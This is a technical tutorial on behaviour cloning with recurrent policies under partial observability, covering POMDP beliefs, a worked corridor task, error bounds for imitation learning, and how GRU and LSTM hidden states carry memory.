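# Behaviour cloning with recurrent policies under partial observability, and why their hidden states are hard to interpret

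## Acting when the situation is only partly visible

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method that trains a program to act by having it predict what an expert did. The expert can be a person, such as a driver or a doctor, or another program. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule that takes the information available at some moment and gives a probability to each possible action. Often the latest camera image or test result is not enough to determine the right action, because the decisive fact was visible earlier but no longer is. A policy for such settings needs memory, usually in the form of a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and updates it as new information arrives. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, without anyone assigning a meaning to those numbers.

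Recurrent clones have a reputation for being opaque. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023) describes the hidden states of recurrent networks as "rarely amenable to meaningful interpretation" and uses a different kind of model for that reason. Yet researchers have been interpreting hidden states for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Elman in 1991 traced how the hidden state of a small recurrent network changed as it processed a sentence word by word, and that around 2015 others found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Those networks processed text and did not choose actions, so the findings don't settle whether the hidden states of recurrent clones can be interpreted. That depends on what the policy has to remember and on what someone wants from an interpretation.

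Hüyük and colleagues have a medical use in mind. A patient who may be developing Alzheimer's disease visits a clinic every six months. At each visit, the doctor gets a score for the patient's cognitive impairment and decides whether to order an MRI scan, which is often informative but expensive. The doctor cannot see directly whether the patient is healthy, mildly impaired or demented, and what a middling score suggests depends on whether it follows years of good scores or a steady decline.

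A clone trained on enough of these records could predict fairly well whether the doctor will order a scan next time, which would help a hospital plan its scanner hours. It would help much less in explaining why the hospital's clinics differ in how often they scan, or why one patient waited a year. A doctor may skip a scan because they are confident that the patient is well, or because they are confident that the patient is already ill and the scan would change nothing. The prediction "no scan" is correct in both cases, but an auditor would treat them very differently.

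### States, observations and histories

A *demonstration* is the record of one run by the expert, step by step: what the expert observed and what the expert did. In the clinic it is one patient's file. The *observation* at step $t$, written $o_t$, is whatever arrives at that step, and $a_t$ is the action that follows. The *history* is everything up to the present,

$$\eta_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

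and a policy with full memory gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid \eta_t)$.

The standard model of the world behind these records is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

- the *states*, which are complete descriptions of the situation, exactly one of them true at each step (a set $S$ with members $s$);
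- the *actions* open to whoever is deciding (a set $A$ with members $a$);
- the *observations* that can arrive (a set $\Omega$ with members $o$);
- the *transition probabilities*, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$;
- the *observation probabilities*, the chance of observing $o$ once the world is in state $s'$, written $O(o \mid s')$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The full definition also includes a reward for each action in each state and lets the observation depend on the action. Behaviour cloning does not use the reward, since it copies the expert's actions whether or not they led to high reward.

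Under partial observability, the current observation does not determine the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and one intersection looks much like another. If the robot chooses its action from the latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness helps, because the robot then occasionally does the right thing and is less likely to get stuck in a loop. To act well, it has to use its earlier actions and observations to work out which of the similar places it is in.

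This problem still arises in robotics. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a cup, inspects it and puts it back where it was. The camera images before and after the inspection are almost identical, but the correct next action is different. On three real tasks that required memory, the paper's policy, which processes the whole history, succeeded 72% of the time. π0.5, a much larger policy that acts on the present view, never succeeded. The two policies also generate movements differently, so the gap does not measure the value of memory alone.

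### The corridor task

A small artificial example allows exact calculation. A walker approaches a junction where a prize lies to the left or right with equal probability. On the way, a lamp flashes three times, and each flash points to the correct side with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The walker then goes down a blank corridor to the junction, where it must turn left or right. The expert walks to the junction and turns to the side that more flashes pointed to.

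In this POMDP, a state consists of the prize's side and the walker's position. The actions are forward, left and right. The four observations are a flash to the left, a flash to the right, blank corridor, and junction. Walking forward changes the walker's position but not the prize's side. The observations are random only at the lamp.

The design descends from the T-maze, which Bakker used in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) to test whether recurrent networks can retain information over long gaps. A single, perfectly reliable sign at the start of that maze shows where the goal is, so the walker has one bit to remember along the corridor. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) still includes the T-maze, with a corridor of length ten. With the unreliable lamp, a policy has to combine several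 pieces of evidence as well as remember the result.

Pinto, Koay and colleagues (2018), in *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality*, gave mice a similar task in a virtual T-maze, where brief visual cues appear along the stem. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* describes a version in which towers appear on both sides for 200 cm, followed by a 100 cm delay, and the mouse gets a sweet drink for turning to the side that had more towers. The count determines the correct turn in this maze, but in the corridor task it is only evidence, and the majority can be wrong.

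Three flashes can come in eight different sequences. By the time the walker reaches the junction, all eight have led to the same view, after the same blank corridor and the same steps forward. A policy that depends only on what is visible at the junction must therefore give the same probabilities after every sequence, and it finds the prize half the time whatever those probabilities are. The expert finds it whenever at least two flashes were correct, which has probability

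$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Keeping a few recent observations does not supply the missing information unless they include one from before the corridor. If the corridor is ten steps long, the last eleven observations are ten blanks and a junction. Bakker makes the same objection to policies with a fixed window.

The expert sees only what the clone sees, the flashes and not the prize, so the history fully determines what it does. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume this when they analyse imitation with memory. Under this assumption, a clone with enough memory can in principle match the expert exactly. If the expert could also see the prize, no amount of memory would let the clone do so.

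### Belief

How sure should a walker be, after some flashes, that the prize is on the left? The answer is the *belief*, the probability distribution over states given the history:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid \eta_t).$$

Nobody has to recompute it from the whole history each time. The old belief, the last action and the new observation are enough, and the calculation has two steps, which Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, write as separate operations. First comes a prediction of where the action has taken the world, before the new observation counts for anything:

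$$\tilde b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

Then Bayes' rule corrects the prediction. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of the new observation in that state, and divides by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to one:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\, \tilde b_{t+1}(s')}{Z}.$$

In the corridor task the prediction step is trivial, because the position is never in doubt and the prize never moves. Only the correction does any work. If $p$ is the probability that the prize is on the left, a flash to the left changes it to

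$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}.$$

If the belief in left starts at 0.5, three left flashes in a row raise it to 0.8, then 0.941, then 0.985. The sequence left, right, left moves it to 0.8, back to 0.5, and up to 0.8 again. Each left flash multiplies the odds on left by four and each right flash divides them by four, so after $n_L$ left and $n_R$ right flashes, in any order, the odds are $4^{\,n_L - n_R}$ to 1. The odds are therefore 64 to 1 after the first sequence and 4 to 1 after the second.

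| Flashes | Possible orders | Chance of this count | Belief in left | Expert turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left | 1 | 0.26 | 0.985 | left |
| 2 left, 1 right | 3 | 0.24 | 0.8 | left |
| 1 left, 2 right | 3 | 0.24 | 0.2 | right |
| 3 right | 1 | 0.26 | 0.015 | right |

A walker is equally likely to see a blank stretch of corridor, or the junction itself, wherever the prize is. Each of these observations multiplies the probabilities of both sides by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the belief, stays the same. A walker who keeps the belief up to date reaches the junction with exactly the belief they had after the third flash.

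The prediction step is useful when actions have uncertain effects. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is a recognisable goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a walker that would leave the row stays put. The walker starts on one of the three plain squares with equal chance, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief shifts from one third each to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the walker is probably on the fourth square, even though every square it has seen looked the same.

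The belief is the natural standard for judging memory because it is a *sufficient statistic* of the history. Once someone has the correct belief, the rest of the history adds nothing about the current state, and a policy can maximise reward using the belief alone. Knowing only the most probable state is not enough. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and a person can listen for it at a small penalty, hearing it on the correct side with probability 0.85. The best plan is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If the probability drops to 0.65, the difference has to be five. Someone who remembered only which door was more likely to hide the tiger could not follow either plan.

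The corridor expert does not use the finer distinctions. It turns left at 0.8 just as it does at 0.985, so its turns at the junction do not show how strong the evidence was.

### The network's hidden state

To compute a belief one needs the transition and observation probabilities. A clone has only demonstrations, and a recurrent clone learns an update of its own. Its *hidden state* is the vector of numbers $h_t$ that the network carries from one step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set the two updates side by side:

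$$b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Both $f$ and $u_\theta$ take the previous value, the last action and the new observation. The rules of probability and the model of the world determine $f$, while training determines $u_\theta$ by adjusting the network's weights, $\theta$. Because of this similarity, a recurrent network could implement the belief update, but any given network may not.

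Writers on POMDPs often use "hidden state" for the state of the world, because the decision-maker cannot see it. Arcieri and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with the hidden states of a recurrent network. From here on, the term means only the network's vector. Suppose that two of three flashes pointed left but the prize is on the right. The state of the environment is then "right", the belief that the prize is on the left is 0.8, and the hidden state is a list of perhaps thirty-two numbers. Those numbers can depend on where the prize is only through the flashes.

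Researchers have two basic tools for finding out what such a list contains. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from hidden states, such as whether most of the flashes pointed left. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to test whether the action changes as an interpretation predicts. The two can disagree. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on numbers that have no causal connection to the output. For example, a probe might predict the majority side almost perfectly from a clone's hidden state halfway down the corridor. An experimenter could then alter that state so that the probe's prediction flips from left to right, and let the clone walk on. If the clone still turns left at the junction, its choice does not depend on the trace of the flashes that the probe found.

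## Behaviour cloning as supervised classification

Training shapes a clone's hidden state only through the actions the clone has to predict. The training objective is the same for policies without memory and is easiest to derive for them, so we assume for now that the policy sees the complete state $s_t$ at every step.

Researchers were cloning the behaviour of drivers and pilots long before they had a good theory of behaviour cloning. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a three-layer neural network to map a camera image and laser range readings to a direction of travel. The network learned from simulated road images and then steered a test vehicle along real roads. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a project in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. This produced about 90,000 records, each pairing a control action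 with the situation that preceded it. A standard learning program turned each pilot's records into decision trees, which then flew the simulated plane.

### The likelihood of a demonstration

Let a demonstration $\tau$ have $H$ steps, where $H$ is the *horizon*. If a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ had been acting, the probability of this exact run would have been

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

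The environment contributes the starting probability $P_0$ and the transition probabilities $T$, and the policy contributes the rest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \log P_0(s_0) + \sum_t \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The first two terms do not contain $\theta$, so they are the same for every candidate policy. Choosing the policy that makes $n$ demonstrations most probable therefore amounts to minimising

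$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} -\log \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t).$$

Each term is the *log loss* on one step, the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone gave to the expert's action. This is the usual loss for training a classifier, and here the input is the state and the correct label is the expert's action.

Suppose the doctor in the Alzheimer's clinic could see each patient's true condition. In one short record, the patient is healthy at the first visit and the doctor orders no scan, then the patient is mildly impaired at the second and the doctor orders one. Say that 70% of patients are healthy at the first visit, and that a healthy patient becomes mildly impaired by the next visit with probability 0.1. Clone A assigns probability 0.8 to "no scan" for a healthy patient and 0.6 to "scan" for a mildly impaired one. Clone B assigns 0.9 and 0.4 to the same choices.

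| | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the record | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0336 | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0252 |
| Log loss | 0.223 + 0.511 = 0.734 | 0.105 + 0.916 = 1.022 |

The record is a third more probable under A than under B. The 0.7 and the 0.1 appear in both products, so someone who didn't know how fast the disease progresses would still prefer A by the same margin. Cloning can therefore work from files alone, without a model of the disease, a reward or new patients.

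Log loss also gives sensible results when the expert is inconsistent. If the doctor scanned seven of ten mildly impaired patients, the total loss on those ten visits is lowest when the clone gives scanning a probability of 0.7. That total is 6.11, compared with 6.93 at 0.5 and 7.65 at 0.9. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss for a single step is 6.9 if the clone gave the recorded action a probability of 0.001, and infinite if it gave that action a probability of zero.

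### Mistakes that change what comes next

Unlike a photograph classifier's labels, a clone's actions affect what it sees next. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose arm blocks the camera's view of the object it is reaching for. The derivation above scores the clone only in states that the expert reached, but the clone can leave those states during a *rollout*, when it acts by itself. Bain and Sammut found that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data.

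Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a deterministic expert, and let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over all steps. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. The first mistake therefore comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the analysis assumes the worst, which is full cost at every remaining step, and there are at most $H$ of those. This gives

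$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t} \varepsilon_t\, H \;=\; H^2 \varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ steps, a tenth of the run. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be 0.1 steps. At 1,000 steps with the same error rate, the bound is 1,000 steps, so it no longer rules out a clone that fails at every step.

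This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a driving clone can make a mistake only on the first step, with probability 0.1, and that the mistake leaves it in a ditch for all 100 steps. Its average error rate on the expert's states is 0.1/100 = 0.001, and its expected cost is exactly 10, which equals the bound.

### Correction by the expert

Most mistakes do not end in a ditch. A driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back, but a clone may never have seen how, because the expert rarely drifted. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

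1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone, and go back to step 2.

The expert can also choose the actions part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first clone does not fill the dataset with situations a better clone would never reach.

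The benefit depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that a clone with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most $uH\varepsilon$. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 2, the bound falls from 10 to 0.2. In the ditch example, $u$ is 100, so the bound remains 10.

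DAgger needs an expert who will answer queries and a setting where an imperfect clone can act safely, which a clinic is not. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) clones clinicians' decisions using only existing records, and rules out trying policies on patients as unethical and impractical.

### What log loss guarantees

For more than a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument against learning from a fixed set of records. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem disappears under log loss. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, $R$ the largest total reward possible in one run, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies among which training chooses. For a deterministic expert $\pi^*$ and the clone $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss on $n$ demonstrations,

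$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R \,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A neural network offers infinitely many policies, and there the theory replaces $|\Pi|$ with the number of policies needed to approximate all the others.

If the policy can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step, then $R = H$ and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and 14 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps. In the corridor task, the only reward comes at the end, so $R = 1$ and a longer corridor does not raise the bound.

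The proof looks at whole runs. Let $\rho$ be the probability that clone and expert disagree at least once in a run. The clone loses at most $R\rho$, because runs without a disagreement are identical. It also makes no difference which of them is in control when one measures $\rho$, since everything up to the first disagreement is the same either way. The change of states that drove the older analysis therefore adds nothing here. What remains is to show that training makes $\rho$ small. By the derivation above, the log loss summed over a run measures the probability of the whole run, so minimising it brings the clone's distribution over runs close to the expert's. Foster and colleagues measure the closeness by the squared Hellinger distance,

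$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

This distance is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with no $H$ in it, and $\rho$ is at most four times the distance.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound being tight because the two results use different measures of error. Suppose a clone makes ten mistakes on 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. Its error rate is 0.001 wherever the mistakes fall, but they could ruin ten runs if each falls in a different run, and only one if they all fall in the same run. The quadratic bound uses only the error rate, so it has to allow for the first case. The newer analysis bounds the share of runs that contain any mistake, which limits how many runs can be ruined.

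The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert's policy is among the candidates. The technical name for this is *realisability*.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. With a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$, and the bound for per-step rewards is quadratic again.
- The expert is deterministic. With an expert who sometimes acts at random, the worst-case loss is roughly $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.
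- The demonstrations are independent runs, from the same environment in which the clone will act.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible log loss. A small shortfall adds a proportionally small amount to the bound.

Under these assumptions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on linear growth in every environment. Interaction can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's early behaviour is hard to copy but any deviation from it is easy to correct later.

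Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The gap to the expert did not widen with the horizon in either, but it did in a task where the policy had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which must be a more complex policy when the sequences are longer. This matters for policies with memory because longer tasks often require remembering more, and the bound accounts for that only through the size of the policy class.

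### Continuous actions and experts outside the class

The guarantee is based on how often the clone disagrees with the expert, which makes sense for "left" and "right" but not for a steering angle. A clone that is always off by a thousandth of a degree disagrees with the expert at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in the worst case, error with continuous actions grows exponentially with the horizon, not quadratically. Even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert can have a rollout error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the horizon.

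The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert, and gives the clone too few demonstrations to tell which environment and expert produced them. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own environment but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not match the demonstrations. Whatever the clone learns, small errors grow in one of the environments.

Clones can avoid the failure in this construction by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by choosing actions at random in a way that depends strongly on the state. Sufficiently varied expert data also prevents it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data as remedies. The walking figure of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions but showed no growth with the horizon, so exponential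 growth is possible but not typical. The exponential result does not apply to the corridor and the clinic, which have discrete actions.

The realisability assumption, that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, is a more serious problem under partial observability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it fails. Even if some candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, minimising log loss can select one whose squared distance is about $H\varepsilon^2$. Any other objective that sums a loss over steps also has a worst-case factor that grows in proportion to $H$. One reason they give for the assumption failing is that the expert uses the full history while the clone sees only the present.

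A memoryless clone in the corridor task is in that position. The view at the junction is always the same, so the clone's best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each turn. This gives a log loss of 0.693 per run, which more demonstrations do not lower. A clone that uses the flashes can reduce the loss to zero.

### Histories as states

Giving the clone a memory does not require a new theory. Let the history $\eta_t$ take the place of the state. The next history is the present one with $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ added, so only the new observation is uncertain, and its probability is

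$$P(o_{t+1} \mid \eta_t, a_t) = \sum_{s'} O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

This probability is the total $Z$ that Bayes' rule divided by in the belief update. After one left flash, for example, the belief in left is 0.8, and the next flash points left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Neither the belief nor this probability depends on the clone's parameters. The probability of a demonstration is again a product of environment terms and policy terms, now $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \eta_t)$, and the environment terms drop out as before. Foster and colleagues apply their results to language models in this way, treating the prompt and all the text so far as the state.

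The substitution is valid only if the expert's action depends on the recorded history alone:

$$P(a_t \mid \eta_t, s_t) = \pi^*(a_t \mid \eta_t).$$

The corridor expert satisfies this condition, but any expert who sees more than the clone does not. One example is a doctor who notices that a patient seems confused, orders a scan and writes down only the score.

Histories also make it harder to assume a small policy class. With three possible scores and a choice of scan or no scan, there are $3^{10} \times 2^9$, or about 30 million, possible histories by a patient's tenth visit. The Alzheimer's records that Pace and colleagues use cover 1,625 patients. A table with one row per history would be almost empty and would need new rows for every further visit. The clone has to treat many histories alike and use the same parameters at each step, which a recurrent network does by applying one learned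 update repeatedly.

### Imitation without copying actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is another way to learn from demonstrations. It looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, then computes a policy that maximises this reward. From the corridor demonstrations, it might infer that the walker wants the prize. The resulting policy could use a fourth flash sensibly, whereas a clone trained on three flashes has no data about a fourth. Unlike cloning, this method has to assume that the expert pursues some reward well.

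*Adversarial imitation* trains a second network to distinguish the policy's runs from the expert's, and adjusts the policy until the second network can no longer tell them apart. This matches both the policy's actions and the states it visits to the expert's, so it addresses drift directly. However, the policy has to act in the environment during training. Inverse reinforcement learning usually requires this too, or else a model of the environment, though Pace and colleagues list a version that works from fixed records.

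Pace and colleagues argue that an inferred reward states a goal but leaves unclear how an observation affects the choice of action, because someone must still run an opaque learning algorithm to get from the reward to a policy. A clone represents that link directly, though whether a person can follow it depends on the clone's form.

### Which clones a person can read

When the state is visible, the simplest clone is a table. A row such as "mildly impaired: scan with probability 0.7" fully describes how the clone treats those patients. A linear classifier computes the log-odds of a scan as a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weight on the impairment score is 0.69, each extra point doubles the odds, provided the other inputs stay the same. A small decision tree is just as easy to read. One take-off rule that Bain and Sammut obtained from a pilot's records keeps the pitch level if the plane's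 nose is above a certain angle, and otherwise pulls up strongly once the plane is moving. Anyone can apply this rule by hand, even to a situation that no pilot encountered.

These clones are readable because their inputs have names and there are few steps between input and action. Larger trees have more of these steps, which makes them harder to read. Bain and Sammut concede that cloned rule sets are "very often large and difficult to understand", and they cut their rules for a left turn drastically before printing them. The simplest clone also may not fly best. *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001) compares several forms of clone and finds that rules in formal logic were the simplest, but trees of another kind were the most robust.

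A deep network has neither advantage. Its inputs may be thousands of pixels that mean little individually. Each layer mixes the outputs of the layer before, so the effect of one weight depends on many others, and the hidden units have no predefined meaning. Even a network without memory can therefore be hard to interpret. Pomerleau reported, for example, that ALVINN's internal representation differed dramatically with the training conditions, although the task was always to follow a road.

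The cloned autopilot did have a simple memory. The flight plan had seven stages, each with its own set of trees, and handwritten code tracked the current stage and switched to the next set when the stage changed. A programmer decided what each stage number meant before training, which nobody does for a recurrent clone's hidden state.

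## Recurrent policies and how they are trained

At the junction, a clone without memory can only give each turn a probability of 0.5, because its input there does not include the flashes. A recurrent policy carries the effect of the flashes forward in its hidden state.

### Update and readout

At each step, a recurrent policy follows the hidden-state update introduced earlier with a second calculation, the *readout*:

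$$h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid \eta_t) = g_\theta(a \mid h_t, o_t).$$

The readout $g_\theta$ turns the new hidden state $h_t$ and the current observation $o_t$ into action probabilities. Many implementations drop $o_t$ from the readout because $h_t$ already depends on it. The hidden state starts each run at a fixed value, usually all zeros.

Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, give the standard form of the update. For a single layer it is

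$$h_t = \phi(V h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the step's new input written as a vector, $V$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants, and $\phi$ is a function applied to each number separately. A common choice for $\phi$ is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

One unit is enough for the corridor task. Let $x_t$ be +1 for a left flash, −1 for a right flash and 0 for anything else, and let the update simply add:

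$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

The sequence left, right, left takes the unit from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again. The blank corridor adds nothing, so the unit still holds 1 at the junction. The readout then gives a left turn a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w h_t})$. The sign of $h_t$ determines which turn is more probable, and the weight $w$ determines by how much. With $w = 5$, the correct turn has a probability of 0.993 when two of the three flashes are on the same side, and almost 1 when all three are. The average log loss per run is 0.003, compared with 0.693 for the memoryless clone.

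This unit also happens to encode the belief. The odds that the prize is on the left are $4^{h_t}$ to 1, so with $w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ the readout would equal the belief, 0.8 or 0.985. Training pushes $w$ higher because the labels are the expert's turns, which the flashes determine completely even though they leave the prize's side uncertain.

Anyone who knows these weights can read the hidden state as the number of left flashes minus the number of right flashes. But these weights were chosen by hand, and training has to find workable weights from a random start.

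### Backpropagation through time

The loss is the same sum of log losses as before, except that the hidden state replaces the history. Training examples are now ordered sequences instead of separate steps. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, describe the same change in reinforcement learning, where the policy includes a recurrent network and the stored data must be episodes instead of single transitions.

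The standard training procedure, *backpropagation through time*, treats the run as one very deep network whose layers all share the same weights:

1. Run the policy through the recorded observations and actions of a demonstration, storing every hidden state.
2. Add up the log losses on the expert's actions.
3. Work backwards from the last step, computing how a small change to each hidden state would have changed the later losses.
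4. Add up each weight's effect over all the steps that used it, and adjust the weight to reduce the loss.

Let $\ell_T$ be the loss at step $T$. Its dependence on the weights of the update is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k \le T} \frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial h_T} \left( \prod_{j=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right) \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial \theta},$$

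where the last factor counts only the direct effect of the weights at step $k$. The product in the middle has one factor for each step between $k$ and $T$, and this is why long delays are hard to learn.

Suppose the counter leaks, so that $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. Every factor in the product is then 0.9. If a flash comes 50 steps before the junction, the product is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so the training signal from the loss at the junction is about 200 times weaker for that flash than it would be with no delay. With a factor of 1.1, the product is 117, and a single demonstration can change the weights far too much. These problems are called *vanishing* and *exploding* gradients.

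A leak also distorts the count. If the factor is below 0.618, the latest flash outweighs the previous two combined, so the sequence left, left, right produces a right turn.

A factor of exactly 1 avoids all this, but training has to reach that value and keep it there. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.98 shrinks the signal to 0.36 of its original size, and 1.02 multiplies it by 2.7. Outside the toy example, camera images of a corridor are never perfectly blank, so a unit that always keeps everything would also add their small contributions to the count.

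### Gates

*Gated* networks solve this by letting the amount of forgetting depend on the input. Cho and colleagues introduced the *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, in 2014. Its update has four parts:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

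Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which gives values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The *update gate* $z_t$ sets how much of each old value the candidate replaces. The *reset gate* $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into computing the candidate. When all its entries are near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new input. Some papers swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$.

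A single GRU unit can handle the corridor. Suppose that on each flash both gates are close to 1 and the candidate is $\tanh(h_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t)$. The sequence left, left, right then gives the unit values of 0.197, 0.378 and 0.176. In the corridor the update gate closes, and the unit stays near 0.176 until the junction, where the positive sign gives a left turn. The other two orders end at 0.195 and 0.200, so the unit's final value depends slightly on the order of the flashes, which the expert ignores.

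The old state contributes directly to the new one with a factor of $1 - z_t$. If the update gate $z_t$ stays at 0.01 throughout the corridor, the factor over 50 steps is still 0.61, and at 0.001 it is 0.95. Training usually has to lower the gate to such values, because in a new GRU with small weights and zero biases it starts at about 0.5, and $0.5^{50}$ is around $10^{-15}$. Alternatively, an initial gate bias of −4.6 starts it at about 0.01.

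The older *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries two vectors, a cell $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = q_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

A GRU erases the old value in the same proportion as it writes the new one. An LSTM has separate gates for forgetting ($f_t$) and writing ($i_t$), so it can keep the whole old value and add to it. With both gates at 1 and a candidate $\tilde c_t$ of ±1 on flashes and 0 elsewhere, the cell is exactly the counter from before. The cell $c_t$ and the output $h_t$ both pass to the next step, so together they make up the LSTM's hidden state. Someone who records only $h_t$ can miss information stored in the cell while the output gate $q_t$ is closed.

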